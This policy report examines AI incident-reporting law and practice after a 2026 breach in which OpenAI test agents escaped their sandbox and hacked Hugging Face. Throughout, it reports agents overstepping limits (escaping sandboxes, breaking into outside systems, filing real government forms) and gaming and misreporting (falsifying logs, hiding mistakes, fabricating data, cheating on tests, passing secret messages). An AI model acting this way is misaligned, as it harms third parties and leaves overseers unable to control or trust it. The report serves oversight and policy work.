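### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

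The plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body to test powerful models before release. It is patterned on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies' plan includes no such supervision, and the founders haven't explained how they would enforce their standards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

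The new body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying outside auditors, according to reports that Stan summarises. A common reporting standard could help by making companies count the same events in the same way. The published plans don't establish whether the body would collect the reports itself, investigate them or pass the lessons to other developers.

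## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the AI incident-reporting laws

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach to any American authority, even though California already had a law on reporting AI incidents and New York and Illinois had passed similar ones.

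### The breach

The test was meant to measure the agents' hacking skills. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

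KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with the research group Redwood Research. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

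Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for helping to investigate. But OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

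The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, can't fully explain why OpenAI missed them. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

### What other developers found

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. More cases followed over the next few months.

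| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki | Outside researchers published it in September |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May | Outside researchers published it in September |
| An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering it |
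| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website | Anthropic told the government, then published it in October |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google confirmed it nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the Australian and Google cases, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) is the source for the visa case. OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems case. It says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

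This sequence is good evidence for pooling because one disclosure brought out others. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the breach, developers quickly identified incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some companies may have already known about their own cases and felt safer publishing them after OpenAI had gone first.

If OpenAI had investigated the irregular activity in May and told other developers, they could have checked their own test environments two months sooner. Publicity alone didn't prevent similar incidents. Anthropic's model filed its visa applications in May and August, and the August ones came after the whole industry had heard about Hugging Face. The model had instructions to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. A developer that had checked only for hacking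 could easily have missed this.

### California's threshold

California's law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, they have 15 days from discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An event counts if it fits any of these descriptions:

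- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
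- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents falsified logs, which makes deception much more likely. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an escape. The main doubt is whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, given that it caused limited financial harm.

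At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings came out 16 days later. They might not have changed Snow's view, but the timing illustrates a flaw in the law. A developer can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous the deception was, and often only a full investigation can establish this. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce such information, so the law shouldn't require it beforehand.

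The office defends the high threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach that affects an AI company. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary data theft but less convincing when hundreds of agents have escaped from their developer and attacked another company, which is close to the danger the law was written to address.

### What California can publish

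From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. In principle these reports will form a small public pool of incident data, but they may contain little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

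Even if developers did report incidents, engineers would learn little from the totals. Suppose the office received four reports and announced that three involved deception. Another developer wouldn't know what the models had done or which safeguard had failed. If the office described the events in more detail, readers could probably guess the company, because so few firms train frontier models. Individual reports don't contain much either, since state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena note.

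SB 53 also has a separate channel through which large developers summarize for the state the risks of using their own models internally. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena think such secrecy can go too far, since federal agencies may be better able than a state office to act on a warning.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a broader California bill that would have required annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, and the state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach.

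### The European duty to report

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

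DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident. The event must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit any of these neatly. It fits better under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. Developers that sign the code agree to send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The European Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point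 out that the guidelines aren't binding. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may not be covered.

Near misses have only a minor place in the code. When developers report a serious incident, they include related patterns from their monitoring, which can include near-miss data. If an agent escapes its sandbox and only luck prevents harm, there is no serious incident, so the developer has no report in which to include the near miss.

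OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no report on RubyGems or the German wiki, which suggests that it interprets "serious" narrowly. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their breaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

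Some lawyers say the AI Act doesn't cover these events, because it exempts research and testing before a product's release. If they are right, the law has a large gap. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer's internal models are often more capable than its public ones, and that it may run them with fewer safeguards. A further problem for pooling is that even when a report reaches the AI Office, the EU rules don't require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, as GovAI notes.

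### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, but they define such an incident the same way California does. The shorter deadline won't apply to events outside that definition, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

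Congress has considered broader definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, starts from California's four categories but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control. The bill's definitions don't include "loss of control", but hundreds of agents leaving a sandbox and attacking another company would very likely qualify.

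Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

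Another bill deals with near misses directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran of Texas drafted in June, would give developers seven days to report any of several dangerous events, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to other systems. Developers would also have to report when such an event was reasonably likely and would have been a serious risk, and only luck or someone else's actions prevented it. If a developer left a model's weights on an unprotected server for a weekend and nobody found them, California's law would not require a report, but this bill probably would.

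The bill also has a safe harbour that goes further than aviation's. Nobody could use a report against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Litigants and governments could still use evidence they had obtained independently. However, the reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and the bill provides for sharing them only within the government. The Commerce Department could use them to prevent a danger, which presumably includes warning other companies, but the bill doesn't require it to pass on the lessons.

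The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes something closer to a pool. The federal standards agency NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and failures, with common definitions and a national database. Because reporting would be voluntary, developers could leave out their most embarrassing cases.

Meanwhile, the White House has acted without new legislation. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, President Trump's task force on AI said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report. Such a policy could encourage candour, but company lawyers would be wary of relying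 on it, because another administration could withdraw it and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

### OpenAI's framework and its first six reports

In early September, OpenAI promised to publish rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It made the promise after outside researchers revealed the wiki posts, an episode OpenAI admitted it had not made public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September it released the rules with six reports and said it would publish more regularly.

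All six incidents happened within the previous six months, in systems still under development. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. In one case, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself that encouraged deception. It put them in the summaries that an agent writes so it can continue a long task after running out of room for the full record.

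Another developer could easily act on that last report by searching its own agents' summaries for similar notes, which it might not otherwise have thought to do. Most of the legal regimes would give that developer only a count, or nothing. The reports also cover behaviour that harmed nobody outside the company, which SB 53 and the AI Act mostly leave out.

But OpenAI chose the six incidents itself, so they can't show how often its agents behave this way. If a rival published only two, nobody could tell whether its models were safer or its staff were less forthcoming. A company that publishes its failures may also look worse than one that hides them, as happened with surgical staplers. OpenAI's framework would be more useful if every developer followed the same rules and someone outside the companies could check what they had left out.

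### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations. The table matches each with an event from 2026 that shows why it might help.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI didn't act on warning signs in the weeks before the breach |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine |
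| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents falsified parts of their logs |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU received a report but doesn't have to pass on the lessons |

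Tracing agents to their developers would be especially useful to a pool. The owner of a wiki full of strange posts can't tell which developer to warn, whereas anyone at the scene of a car crash can see who made the car. GovAI's proposal would also help victims report incidents that a developer had missed or chosen not to disclose.

Developers object most to compulsory reporting of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum has a serious concern that reports of minor anomalies would overwhelm regulators. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt to get around a safeguard could produce a huge number of reports. Moran's bill has this problem even though it exempts some behaviour in tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and developers would still have to judge each case within seven days.

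The events of 2026 weaken the case for relying on companies to share near misses voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum, and all four had agents that broke into outside systems. They may have warned each other privately about some of the earlier signs, but any warnings didn't prevent the later incidents.

To keep the number of reports manageable, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form, and send urgent reports only for the worst. When speed matters, a developer could send a short notice at once and the details after it has contained the damage. An early notice would also have suited the Australian case. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

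A workable rule might combine the two approaches. It would require an individual report whenever an agent got out of its sandbox or into someone else's system, whether or not it did any harm. For failed attempts, it would require a quarterly total, along with the number of test runs as a measure of exposure. A safe harbour would matter most for the individual reports, because they could otherwise become evidence in a lawsuit.

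### Across borders and beyond the largest developers

Singapore proposed an international pilot in October 2026. National systems aren't enough because incidents can cross borders. That year, agents from American companies affected an Australian government portal and a German wiki. When OpenAI notified Australia, it wrote to a general public email address. Even an agreed list of contacts in each country would have helped. The EU's law already lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement, so governments could exchange reports without first agreeing on a definition of an incident.

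Matias and Zhang think reporting must also reach well beyond the frontier developers. New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, which excludes smaller models that have become capable enough to do damage. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one device to another.

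Open models are also difficult to monitor. Suppose a small accounting firm downloads one, builds an agent with it and connects the agent to its clients' payroll records, and the agent deletes them. The model's developer never sees the logs, and the accounting firm is not a frontier developer, so under laws like New York's neither has to report the deletion. If the model fails in the same way at a hundred other firms, it's possible that no one will connect the cases.

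According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. About half of the tools people downloaded were for unconstrained environments, and most of those could act, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang therefore want the law to account for how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where it operates. They also want reporting duties to cover everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the firm that deploys an agent.

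This would cover the payroll case, but it would be much harder to run than a scheme for six or seven large companies. Thousands of small firms would have to recognise an incident and know where to report it, and many of their reports would be poor. Matias and Zhang recommend common standards and a system that makes reporting easy. A regulator could start with agents that handle money or medical records, and leave the rest to a voluntary database such as the one in H.R. 9333.

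They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead the people who investigate them, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The falsified logs at OpenAI show that the risk is real. Unlike a crashed car, an agent might edit the record of its own incident if it has access to its activity log. Before contributing such logs to a pool, developers would have to record agents' activity with a separate system that the agents can't change.
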